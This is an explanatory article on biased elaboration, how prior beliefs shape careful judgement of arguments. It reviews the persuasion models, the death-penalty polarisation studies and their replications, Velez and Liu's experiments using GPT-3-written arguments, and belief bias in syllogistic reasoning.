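# Biased elaboration: how prior beliefs shape careful judgement of arguments

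## What biased elaboration means

Biased elaboration is thinking hard about an argument, but mainly in one direction, towards either accepting or rejecting its conclusion. The term comes from the psychology of persuasion, where elaboration means thinking carefully about an argument's content, including how it relates to what one already knows. Its counterpart, objective processing, takes as much effort, but the result depends on the argument's merits.

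Much of the research concerns people's prior beliefs. An argument is congenial to readers who already believe its conclusion or want to believe it, and uncongenial to readers who reject or dislike it. The prior belief effect is the finding that people rate congenial arguments as stronger than uncongenial ones. The term does not imply a particular cause. The cause might be disconfirmation bias, in which people scrutinise uncongenial arguments for longer and try harder to refute them. It might also be sensible inference, since a reader with good grounds for a belief has some reason to doubt an argument against it. A possible consequence is attitude polarisation, in which opposed groups move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

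Biased elaboration also matters to AI developers, who employ raters to score or compare their systems' answers and use the results to train or test the systems. Many answers come with a rationale, the reasons or steps given to support the answer. A rater can study a rationale closely and still spend most of the effort confirming an answer they expected.

### Elaboration, arguments and cues

The distinction between objective and biased elaboration is part of a larger theory, the elaboration likelihood model. When the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it, nearly every variable studied in persuasion research had increased persuasion in some experiments, reduced it in others and had no effect in the rest. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed that attitudes change by two routes. On the central route, a person thinks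 through the arguments. On the peripheral route, the person responds to a peripheral cue, which is anything in the situation, such as an attractive speaker, that can change an attitude without any processing of the arguments. The central route requires both motivation and ability, and when either is lacking, peripheral cues have more influence.

In this model, an argument is any information in a message that helps a person judge something on the dimensions that matter to them. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains, with a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand below the picture. Statements about tar are arguments to a smoker over fifty, while the scenery is an argument to a teenage smoker who cares about looking tough. A teenager who does not smoke may take the length of the list as a sign that the brand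 is good, in which case the statements work as a cue.

Argument quality, in the ordinary sense, is how well the stated reasons support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Experimenters have needed something easier to measure. In the studies reviewed in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a strong argument is one that usually leads people to think favourable thoughts, and a weak one usually leads them to counterargue, that is, to produce objections while reading or judging it. An argument that is strong in this sense will often be sound, but it need not be.

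Petty and Cacioppo expected careful readers to respond to the merits of arguments. They reasoned that people want correct attitudes, because mistaken ones tend to hurt them, and that careful thought about the relevant information is one of the best ways to get correct attitudes. Impartial scrutiny makes the strengths of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones easier to see. More elaboration should therefore widen the gap between the effects of strong and weak messages, and reduce the effect of cues.

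Experiments support this fairly well. In a 1979 study by Petty and Cacioppo that Kunda describes, students read messages for policies they disliked. Students who expected the policy to affect their own lives found strong arguments more persuasive than other students did, and weak arguments less persuasive. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an online overview, cites Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects, which broadly confirmed the central prediction. The overview also reports the criticism that researchers often treat the effect of argument quality on people as evidence that they elaborated, which makes the prediction circular.

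An early experiment by the psychologist Shelly Chaiken partly escapes that criticism, because she measured thinking separately. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes the experiment. Students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or disparaged undergraduates and then argued for a policy. Students who expected to discuss the policy later responded to the arguments and ignored his likeability, while the others responded to his likeability and ignored the arguments. The first group also recalled more arguments and reported more thoughts about the issue. But the "strong" message had six arguments and the "weak" one had two, and the number of arguments is a standard peripheral cue in Petty and Cacioppo's model. The result is therefore better evidence that involved readers attend to content than that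 they can tell good content from bad.

### Bias from wanting and bias from knowing

Petty and Cacioppo held that elaboration can be objective or biased. People process a message objectively when they seek the truth, whatever it turns out to be, though they may not find it. Processing becomes biased when something encourages or inhibits favourable or unfavourable thoughts in particular. Petty and Cacioppo compare objective processing to "bottom-up" perception, in which mainly the data guide judgement, and biased processing to "top-down" perception, in which existing beliefs guide how a person reads the message and tend to be preserved as a result.

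A couple choosing their first mortgage want the best loan and do not mind which bank offers it, so their thinking is likely to be largely objective. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents may think just as hard, but their thinking is more likely to be biased because one of the possible answers is threatening to them. Petty and Cacioppo regard purely objective and purely biased thinking as rare, since motives compete and most people know somewhat more about one side of an issue than the other.

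Both kinds of elaboration follow the central route. The model predicts that attitudes formed by thinking about arguments will last longer, guide behaviour better and resist later persuasion more than attitudes formed from cues. Petty and Cacioppo attribute this durability to the mental work of repeatedly recalling and connecting beliefs about the issue. One-sided thinking should have the same effect, so a conclusion reached by biased elaboration could be as hard to change as one reached fairly.

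The bias can come from motivation or ability. In a motivational bias, the reader wants one conclusion to be true or wants to resist another. In an ability bias, the reader's knowledge or circumstances make one side easier to support, even if the reader has no stake in the outcome. For example, someone who knows mainly the facts against a policy will find objections more quickly than supporting points. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) give a typical case of each in *Biased Elaboration*, a later chapter of the same book, where forewarnings motivate biased elaboration and an existing body of organised beliefs about a topic enables it.

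Knowledge does not always bias people's judgement. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, a review of the field, cite 1996 work by Biek and colleagues in which knowledgeable people processed information with more bias than others only when they felt strongly about the issue. When feelings were weaker, knowledge went with more objective processing. Tormala and Rucker take this to mean that intense feeling motivates biased processing and knowledge makes people able to do it. An ability bias in Petty and Cacioppo's sense depends on how one-sided a person's knowledge is, and someone who knows a great deal may well know both sides.

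### Two careful readers, one argument

Suppose two people read this made-up argument with equal care: "Our city should stop charging bus fares. A nearby town dropped its fares two years ago, and passenger numbers have risen by 30 per cent. Buses there also spend less time at stops." One reader already favours free buses and the other opposes them. Afterwards, each writes down the thoughts that came to mind.

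| Reader who favours free buses | Reader who opposes free buses |
|---|---|
| Thirty per cent is a big rise for a bus service. | Thirty per cent of a small number is still a small number. |
| Quicker stops help the people who already ride. | Most of our passengers pay by card, so we would save little time. |
| Some of those new passengers must have left their cars at home. | Some of those new passengers probably used to walk. |
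| People on low wages would gain the most. | The argument leaves out who pays for the lost fares. |
| One town is not much to go on. | Two years is too long for mere novelty to explain. |

Each reader has produced five thoughts about the issue, so counting them would show no difference between the two. Most of the thoughts draw on knowledge or guesses from outside the text, which makes them elaboration. However, the first reader has four favourable thoughts and one unfavourable, and the reverse is true of the second. Subtracting unfavourable from favourable gives +3 for the first reader and −3 for the second. None of the ten thoughts is foolish, and a fair judge of the proposal would probably want most of them, so the bias lies in which thoughts occurred to which reader.

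A reader cannot tell from the lists why they differ. The opponent may dread a higher tax bill, which would be a motivational bias. Or the opponent may be a retired transport planner who worked on two failed schemes for free buses and has no feelings about a third. Petty and Cacioppo would call this an ability bias. On a Bayesian account, however, people should weigh new evidence against what they already know, so the planner may not be making a mistake.

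Changing the argument reveals more about a reader's bias. If we replace the passenger figures with the remark that the mayor's cousin enjoys free buses, an objective reader's thoughts should turn from mostly favourable to mostly unfavourable, while a wholly one-sided reader's thoughts would hardly change. Most real readers fall somewhere in between.

Chen, Shechter and Chaiken found much the same pattern as in the bus example in a 1996 experiment, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood recount. Participants expected to discuss whether broadcasters should report election returns while polls are still open, with a partner who supposedly favoured or opposed the idea. They first read short scenarios meant to make them think about either finding a valid opinion or getting along with other people. Then they read a balanced essay on the issue and listed their thoughts. Both groups listed the same number of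 thoughts about the issue. The partner's view did not sway the group focused on validity, but the group focused on getting along listed thoughts that leaned towards it. The number of thoughts is a rough measure of effort, and the bias came from a partner's opinion rather than the reader's own belief. Still, the experiment used random assignment and found a difference in the direction of thinking without a difference in its amount.

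### Why people need a justification

Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning deals with both what biases careful thinking and what limits that bias. People with an accuracy goal want to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, so they use the beliefs and rules of reasoning they consider most appropriate. People with a directional goal want to reach a particular conclusion, so they use the beliefs and rules most likely to yield it.

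In Kunda's view, people with a directional goal still try to be rational and to build a case that would persuade a "dispassionate observer". They search memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion they want, and sometimes combine what they find into new beliefs. They accept the conclusion only if they can build a case that holds up. People keep an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda takes from Pyszczynski and Greenberg, because they do not notice that they would have recalled different things if they had wanted a different conclusion.

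Kunda also suggests that wanting a conclusion to be true may only lead people to ask whether it is ("Am I extraverted?"). People testing an idea tend to look for instances that fit it, and this ordinary habit could then produce the bias.

Some of Kunda's evidence comes from studies of self-image. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some participants to believe that extraversion was beneficial and others that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts described themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraversion was beneficial, but the extraverts' ratings were still well above the introverts'. Their existing self-knowledge limited how far their self-descriptions could shift. In a related study, people who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more episodes of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled them first. This is some of the more direct evidence for a biased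 memory search, since Kunda concedes that most of it is indirect.

The same limits appear when people judge arguments. Sherman and Kunda gave heavy and light caffeine consumers a detailed report of a study in which caffeine either worsened or slowed a serious disease. Readers with a reason to reject the finding listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated them less sound. But they also distinguished the better parts of the method from the worse ones, as the other readers did, so their reading was both in-depth and biased.

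Kunda used this point to challenge the reassuring interpretation of the involvement experiments. The students in those experiments read arguments for policies they did not want, such as higher tuition fees. Strong arguments moved them, which shows that they noticed strength, but the experiments had no comparison group that wanted the policy. For example, opponents might rate a strong argument 6 out of 10 and a weak one 3, while supporters rate them 8 and 5. Both groups would rate the strong argument three points higher than the weak one, but supporters would rate each argument two points higher than opponents did. An experimenter who tested only opponents would see that they read carefully and distinguished strong arguments from weak ones, but would not see the gap between the groups.

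The main objection to Kunda's theory is that people with different wishes usually hold different beliefs as well. Smokers who doubt a report on smoking may be protecting themselves, or may have thought smoking fairly safe all along. Kunda accepts that many individual studies can be explained this way, but she tried to rule out the explanation in a 1987 experiment on caffeine. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found an article about its risks to women less convincing than women who consumed little did, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men, who presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article, showed no such difference. This is good evidence that wishes can affect judgement independently of beliefs, though it doesn't show how often wishes have the larger effect.

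Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, a rival to Petty and Cacioppo's model, distinguishes three motives. Accuracy motivation is the wish to reach a valid judgement. Defence motivation is the wish to confirm positions tied to one's interests or sense of self, and to challenge positions that threaten them. Impression motivation is the wish to express attitudes that others will find acceptable. The last two are directional goals in Kunda's terms. Any of the three can lead people either to think carefully or to rely on simple rules such as "experts know best".

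In this model, people think until they feel as confident as they want to be, so a motive can change how much they think as well as the direction of their thinking. Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken showed students a poll of student opinion on a campus issue in which they had a stake. A poll that went against their interests appeared to shake their confidence, and they then worked through the arguments in a way that favoured those interests. Students who saw a supportive poll seemed to feel no need to do this. The equal thought counts in the bus example are therefore a simplification, and the disconfirmation model of political reasoning predicts unequal effort.

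### Selective exposure, cues and carelessness

Tormala and Rucker define selective exposure as favouring information that agrees with one's attitude when choosing what to process, and they count it as a form of biased processing. It happens before a person reads an argument, whereas biased elaboration, in the narrower sense, begins once the argument is in front of them. Giving someone an article from the other side overcomes selective exposure but may not reduce biased elaboration. Selective exposure can still contribute to biased elaboration, because years of reading one side's material leave a person with that side's facts.

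Someone who relies on cues thinks about different things from someone whose elaboration is biased, but may think just as much. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students in a multiple-choice exam. The prepared student relates each option to what he knows of the subject. The unprepared student reasons that "a" is rarely correct and that he has already marked "c" twice. He may be concentrating hard, but he is not elaborating, because he is thinking about exams in general rather than the question.

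Cues can still influence elaboration. Chaiken and Maheswaran gave people a description of an invented answering machine, the XT-100, and said it came either from *Consumer Reports*, a trusted magazine, or from a shop's promotional pamphlet. Participants who believed that their opinion mattered were persuaded by clearly strong arguments but not by clearly weak ones, whichever source they were given. When the description mixed strong and weak points, they thought more favourably about the product if the description was said to come from *Consumer Reports*. They were thinking about the arguments, but when these were ambiguous, they interpreted them in line with what the source had led them to expect.

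A hurried reader is as likely to miss a flaw in an argument they agree with as in one they disagree with, and more effort should help with both. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify or answer for their judgements relied less on first impressions and were less influenced by ethnic stereotypes when marking essays, while time pressure made such errors worse. She argues that effort helps only when people have a better way of reasoning available and recognise it as better. In one study by Tetlock and Boettger, people who expected to justify their predictions thought in more complex ways and, as a result, gave more weight to irrelevant information.

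## Supporters and opponents reading the same mixed evidence

In the best-known experiment on biased reading, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) predicted that each side would accept the study that supported its view at face value and look hard for faults in the other, which they called biased assimilation. They also predicted attitude polarisation, because people who accept the evidence for their view and dismiss the rest should become more convinced of it.

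The students rated the study that supported their own view as the better one, and later researchers have repeatedly found the same. The students also reported that supporters' and opponents' views had moved further apart, but researchers who tested this with stronger methods have mostly found that people move towards the evidence, whichever side they started on.

### The 1979 experiment

Lord and colleagues first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about their attitude to the death penalty, whether they believed it deters murder, and whether they thought the relevant research supported their view. They then chose 48 students with strong and consistent answers, 24 on each side. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, the political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, describe the rest of the procedure.

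Each student first read a "results card" with the finding of one study, and rated how far it had changed their attitude to capital punishment and their belief in deterrence. They next read a "criticism card" with the study's method, some objections to it and the researchers' replies. They then rated how well the study had been conducted and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining those ratings, and again rated the change in their views. Finally, they repeated the procedure with the study that had the opposite finding. The scales ran from −8 to 8.

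Both studies were invented. In the updated version that Guess and Coppock used, two researchers compare ten pairs of neighbouring states that are similar in how urban they are. Only one state in each pair has the death penalty, and that state has the higher murder rate in eight of the ten pairs. Critics object that another ten pairs might have given the opposite result, and the researchers reply that they have since made ten new comparisons, seven of which gave the same result. The other study compares crime rates before and after 14 states adopted capital punishment.

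A careful reader could argue either side from material like this. Ten pairs is a small sample, and neighbouring states can differ in many ways besides how urban they are. But a successful repeat with new states is a decent answer to a charge of cherry-picking.

Lord and colleagues varied the order of both the findings and the methods, so each finding appeared with each method. Even if supporters trusted before-and-after comparisons more than opponents did, that would not explain why they preferred the study that supported their view.

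Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure online in 2014 with 118 people (50 supporters and 68 opponents). The table shows their averages beside those from the original study.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 1979 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How well conducted** | | | | |
| Pro-deterrence study | 1.5 | 4.02 | −2.1 | −0.56 |
| Anti-deterrence study | −1.6 | 0.78 | −0.3 | 2.25 |
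| Gap | 3.1 | 3.24 | −1.8 | −2.81 |
| **How convincing** | | | | |
| Pro-deterrence study | 1.4 | 4.00 | −2.1 | −1.54 |
| Anti-deterrence study | −1.8 | −0.10 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Gap | 3.2 | 4.10 | −2.2 | −2.22 |
| **Reported change after reading both** | | | | |
| Support for capital punishment | 1.5 | 2.58 | −1.7 | −3.06 |
| Belief in deterrence | 1.4 | 2.76 | −1.8 | −3.46 |

Two groups of readers tested some 35 years apart favoured their own side's study by about the same amount. The
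 gaps in their ratings differed by about half a point on average, which Guess and Coppock put well within sampling error. The later group rated nearly everything they read more favourably.

The phrase "at face value" fits the individual ratings less well. In 1979 the opponents rated the study on their own side close to neutral, at −0.3 for quality and 0.1 for convincingness, and rated the other study much lower. Everyone who took part had a view on capital punishment, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether readers were too generous to one study, too harsh on the other, or both.

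### How the students said they had changed

When the 1979 students had seen only the results cards, both sides reported shifting their views in the direction of the evidence. Supporters became 1.3 points more favourable to capital punishment after the pro-deterrence result and 0.7 points less favourable after the anti-deterrence one. Opponents became 0.4 points more favourable after the pro-deterrence result and 0.9 points less favourable after the anti-deterrence one.

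This changed once they had read about the methods and criticisms. Supporters said the anti-deterrence study had left them 0.7 points *more* favourable to capital punishment, and opponents said the pro-deterrence study had left them 0.9 points less favourable. Each side reported that both studies had strengthened its existing view.

Taken at face value, this is strong evidence of biased elaboration. The result alone moved people in the expected direction, and the reversal came only when they had details to think about. The 2014 replication supports this less clearly. Supporters reported a shift of 0.22 points towards capital punishment after seeing only the anti-deterrence result, and opponents reported a shift of 0.44 points away from it after seeing only the pro-deterrence one, so some of the resistance appeared before anyone had read about the methods. The total reported shifts were also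 roughly twice as large as in 1979, though Guess and Coppock suspect that the online sliders may have contributed.

### Asking people how much they have changed

These figures for change are all the participants' own estimates. A supporter whose attitude was 6 on a seven-point scale both before and after the experiment might sincerely report a large change, perhaps because an hour of disputing a study has left them feeling surer of themselves. The obvious remedy is to measure people's attitudes before and after the experiment and calculate the difference.

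Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies in which people read essays on two controversial issues. They found substantial biased assimilation, and people who showed more of it reported more attitude change. Reported attitudes to capital punishment also polarised, but the polarisation did not appear when the researchers measured attitudes before and after. Guess and Coppock write that no replication using such measurements has found polarisation.

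Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguish two changes that are both called "polarisation". In the first, which they regard as genuine polarisation, someone moves from a moderate position to a more extreme one. In the second, which they would rather call "articulating a position", someone with no real view moves to a moderate one. They found that genuine polarisation happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often. This is compatible with Guess and Coppock's summary, because a few people can become more extreme without the two groups' averages moving further apart.

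### Why the experiment needed a comparison group

Lord and colleagues gave every student both studies and had no comparison group of similar students who read something else. Even with better measurement, they could not have isolated the effect of the evidence itself.

Suppose supporters of capital punishment start at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, and an hour of thinking and writing about it would by itself move them to 6.5. If the mixed evidence pulls them back by 0.2, they finish at 6.3. An experimenter who compares 6.0 with 6.3 will conclude that the evidence made supporters more extreme, when it left them less extreme than they would otherwise have been. To detect this effect, the experimenter would have to compare them with supporters who spent the hour thinking and writing without seeing the evidence.

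These numbers are made up, but the possibility is serious. Kuhn and Lao offer data suggesting that thinking about the topic, rather than the new evidence, changes people's attitudes in experiments like this. Also, attitudes measured after people have read a study on each side show only the sum of the two studies' effects. A student who moved up by one point after the first study and down by one after the second looks the same as a student who ignored both.

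Guess and Coppock attribute their disagreement with Lord and colleagues mainly to the lack of a comparison between people randomly assigned different evidence. They treat this as separate from the complaint about self-reports. Among their 118 readers of mixed evidence, reported and measured change gave different answers, and they consider both misleading because neither involves that comparison. When they did compare randomly assigned groups, both measures led to the same conclusion.

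### Random doses of evidence

The 118 people belonged to a larger experiment. Guess and Coppock define "backlash" as a person supporting a policy more after reading evidence against it, or less after reading evidence for it, than they would have after reading neither. Nobody can observe the same person in two of these conditions at once. But if people are randomly assigned what to read, the average difference between groups estimates the average effect, which can be calculated separately for supporters and opponents.

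*Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives a corrected count of 686 participants, including 287 supporters and 395 opponents of capital punishment. Each participant read two studies, each of which could favour deterrence, count against it or be inconclusive, making six possible pairs. Participants then rated their attitude to capital punishment and their belief in deterrence on seven-point scales.

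Both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. On both sides, people who had read two pro-deterrence studies believed in deterrence about one point more strongly than people who had read two anti-deterrence studies. Support for capital punishment itself moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, and the estimates behind the opponents' figure are too small to distinguish from zero. This is not very surprising, because someone who thinks executions are wrong can accept that they deter murder and still oppose them.

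People often changed their beliefs more after reading evidence against their own view. Each anti-deterrence study lowered supporters' belief in deterrence by 0.36 points, whereas each pro-deterrence study raised it by only 0.12. Opponents' belief fell by 0.20 after each anti-deterrence study and rose by 0.31 after each pro-deterrence study. If people accepted studies they agreed with and dismissed the others, their beliefs should have changed more after the studies they agreed with. The limits of the scale may explain some of the difference, because a supporter already near the top has little room to rise.

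The closest test of the original claim compares people who read one study on each side with people who read two inconclusive studies. If mixed evidence polarises, it should raise belief in deterrence among supporters and lower it among opponents. Belief was higher after mixed evidence in both groups, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, though only the opponents' difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

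In this experiment, Guess and Coppock followed the 1979 procedure so closely that they, too, had no group that read nothing about capital punishment. If reading any two studies hardened everyone's views by the same amount, they would have missed it. Their other two experiments do include a group that received no information. In one, run roughly ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw either invented graphs about gun laws and crime or nothing. Attitudes barely changed. The clearest effect was that graphs suggesting gun laws do not work reduced support for stricter laws by seven or eight percentage points among people who had favoured them.

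In the other, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Compared with people who saw one video on each side, those who saw two videos in favour of an increase wanted a higher minimum wage, by 60 cents among opponents and $1.40 among supporters. Those who saw two videos against an increase wanted a lower one, by 70 cents among opponents and $1.70 among supporters. Comparisons with a further group, who watched videos on dull points of wage law, showed no sign of backlash either.

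In 23 of the 24 estimates that Guess and Coppock summarise across the three experiments, people moved, on average, in the direction of the information. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average could still hide a minority who moved the other way. But the results show that, at least for these issues, people don't usually move away from the evidence.

### Arguments about the issue each person cares about most

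A defender of polarisation can reply that most people do not care enough about the minimum wage, or about invented statistics on executions, to defend their views. Taber and Lodge, who reported polarisation over gun control and affirmative action in 2006, had already made a similar argument about earlier failures to find it. Velez and Liu designed the five experiments in *Confronting Core Issues* (2024) to meet this objection. In *The Fairest Test*, an essay about the project, Velez recalls that he had trained in Taber and Lodge's school of political psychology and wanted to give their theory the most generous test possible.

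He and Liu asked each participant to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. The researchers then used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to turn each answer into a survey question and write arguments for and against the participant's position. Participants named 66 different topics and, on average, rated their certainty at 97 out of 100.

In the first experiment, 1,782 people wrote down their thoughts about four congenial arguments, four uncongenial ones, or two of each. Velez and Liu told half of them to be fair-minded and the other half not to worry about accuracy. People who saw only uncongenial arguments disparaged them in 25% of responses, compared with 9% for people who saw only congenial ones, and took slightly longer over the task. But afterwards the strength of the two groups' attitudes differed by at most 0.03 points on a seven-point scale.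 The only clear effect on certainty was a small drop among people who saw mixed arguments and were told not to worry about accuracy.

Participants in that experiment gave their views twice within a few minutes, and may have wanted to look consistent. Velez and Liu therefore left a week between the first survey and the arguments in their second experiment. They also had participants rate the arguments. Congenial arguments got higher ratings for strength, and the gap was wider on participants' most important issue than on an issue they only followed. Again there was no polarisation, and people who had read uncongenial or mixed arguments became slightly less certain, especially if told to be accurate.

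In the third experiment, GPT-3 wrote a passionate but civil paragraph against each person's position. People who read this counterargument agreed with their original position about half a point less on the seven-point scale than people who read an unrelated news-style passage. The counterargument did not change how certain its readers were.

#### Hostile wording

The result changed when the arguments became insulting, though less clearly than Velez and Liu's summary suggests. In their fourth experiment, they told the model to write a direct, emotionally charged attack on what the person had said. Someone who wanted free public universities, for instance, read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts".

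Velez and Liu also changed how they measured attitudes. Most participants were already at the top of the old scales, so those scales could not have shown any hardening of their attitudes. The new scales measured how willing people were to defend their position in situations such as a public interview, and to make sacrifices for it. The fifth experiment used the same scales and had both a hostile and a civil version of the argument. The figures below are differences from people who read an unrelated passage.

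| Argument | Willingness to defend the position | Willingness to bear costs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, fourth experiment | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Hostile, fifth experiment | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.20 |
| Civil, fifth experiment | −0.22 | +0.09 (not significant) |

Hostile arguments made people more willing to bear costs in both experiments, but more willing to defend their position only in the first. The civil argument also increased willingness to bear costs, by about half as much. The difference between the two effects was 0.11, which is small given that each estimate has a standard error of 0.07. The evidence that hostility in particular strengthens people's commitment is therefore suggestive, and a direct comparison in a larger sample would help.

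The order of the studies also calls for some caution. An earlier version of *Confronting Core Issues* reported three studies that found no polarisation, and the harsher wording and new scales were introduced after those results. When researchers keep changing an experiment until they find an effect, the effect is sometimes due to chance. But Velez and Liu published their plans for the fourth and fifth experiments in advance, and the effect on bearing costs appeared twice.

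Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with how people evaluate arguments. Velez and Liu suggest that people may simply respond to aggression with aggression. Someone who has just read an insult may be more willing to defend a cause without becoming more confident that it is right, and neither of the new scales measures confidence.

### Marking an argument down and still moving towards it

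In Velez and Liu's first two experiments, people were more disparaging of arguments against their views and, where they gave ratings, rated them lower, but their attitudes stayed the same or softened slightly. The online readers of 2014 rated the study that challenged their views lower, almost exactly as the Stanford students had, while people in the same experiment who read randomly chosen evidence moved their views towards it. So a low rating does not show that the reader has ignored the argument. An opponent of capital punishment can think a pro-deterrence study is poor and still find deterrence slightly more likely after reading it, and a simple probability calculation shows that this is consistent.

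Lord and colleagues thought that biased ratings of the evidence caused polarisation. The bias in ratings has been replicated with students, with online participants and on dozens of issues, but polarisation has not held up as a general rule. This matters for anyone who uses people as judges, such as a company that collects scores from raters. The company receives only the scores, and prior beliefs can distort those even if every rater is learning from the arguments they mark down.

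The mixed-evidence experiments show little about why supporters and opponents rate the same evidence differently. The experimenters did not assign the students' views on capital punishment, so the gap may come from what the students already believed rather than what they wished were true. Kunda's theory faces the same objection. Lord and colleagues even selected students who already thought the relevant research supported their view. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that even polarisation is compatible with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

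The experiment also didn't test whether the students could recognise good evidence. The two invented studies came with similar methods, criticisms and replies, so students who preferred the one that supported their view were not rejecting a better study. To find out whether people will do that, an experimenter has to make one argument better than the other.

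## Experiments that vary both argument quality and the reader's agreement

Lord and colleagues' students read studies of similar quality, and the students in the involvement experiments all disliked the policies they read about, so neither design can compare the effect of an argument's quality with the effect of the reader's beliefs. An experiment that varies both has four kinds of argument: good and bad arguments for conclusions the reader agrees with, and good and bad arguments for conclusions the reader disagrees with. The difference in readers' judgements between good and bad arguments then measures the effect of quality, and the difference between arguments for agreeable and disagreeable conclusions measures the effect of belief.

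People in these experiments usually tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but they also favour conclusions they believe. Belief often has the larger effect, though how much larger depends on the materials. Researchers still disagree about whether belief also changes how well people tell good arguments from bad.

### Syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, so an experimenter can vary its quality without relying on anyone's opinion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, wrote syllogisms whose conclusions sounded true with the terms in one order and false in the other. One set went like this, in slightly simpler wording.

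| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

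The invalid argument with the believable conclusion is easy to accept. Its premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette, in which case the conclusion would be false. We know that other things are addictive, but that doesn't follow from the premises.

In the first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged one argument of each kind, all on different topics. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words that read like news articles. Evans and colleagues told the students to assume everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Other people had rated the believable conclusions at about 6 out of 7 for believability and the unbelievable ones at about 3. Two further experiments followed, with 64 and 32 students. The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument.

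| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the second experiment, a believable conclusion raised acceptance of valid arguments by 24 percentage points (from 62% to 86%) and of invalid arguments by 53 points (from 13% to 66%), an average of 38.5 points. Validity raised acceptance by 20 points when the conclusion was believable and by 49 points when it was not, an average of 34.5. Belief and logic therefore had roughly equal effects. The average effects of belief and logic were 65 and 19 points in the first experiment, and 49.5 and 35.5 points in the third.

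In all three experiments, validity mattered much more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the first and most extreme, students accepted 92% of the believable conclusions whether or not these followed from the premises.

Evans and colleagues used the later experiments to rule out some alternative explanations. The pattern was much the same when students saw the premises without the surrounding passage, and when they did not have to explain their answers. In the third experiment, the researchers stressed twice in the instructions that students should say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed. Belief still had a large effect, though the difference between its effects on valid and invalid arguments fell just short of statistical significance.

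The third experiment also gave each student two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 students who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second; of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the second. The same person seems to follow logic on one problem and belief on the next. If some students had always followed logic and others had always followed belief, the two answers should have matched much more often.

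Evans and colleagues offered three explanations for why belief had less effect on valid arguments. The first is that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only if they disagree. Evans and colleagues compared this to how Lord and colleagues' students treated studies of capital punishment. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call it selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The second, misinterpreted necessity, is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so they go by their beliefs when the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out. The third is that the materials were flawed. The unbelievable conclusions were only mildly unbelievable, about one point below the middle of the scale, so belief may have given students less reason to reject a valid argument than to accept an invalid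 one.

The experiments in the thesis *An investigation into belief biases in reasoning* (1986) found that longer instruction about logical necessity did not remove the pattern. This counts against the second explanation, and the thesis favours selective scrutiny.

### Everyday political arguments

The quality of a syllogism is easy to define, but we learn little about disputes from syllogisms about claims nearly everyone accepts, such as that cigarettes are addictive. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025), by the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, used claims on which people disagree, such as that abortion should be legal. Participants first rated how true they thought each of eight claims was, then rated the quality of one argument about each claim.

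According to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, for example that the rate of gun homicides in the United States is 25 times the average of 22 other rich countries. Bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. To check the arguments for the first two experiments, the researchers asked 49 Americans, mostly Democrats, to compare good and bad versions side by side.

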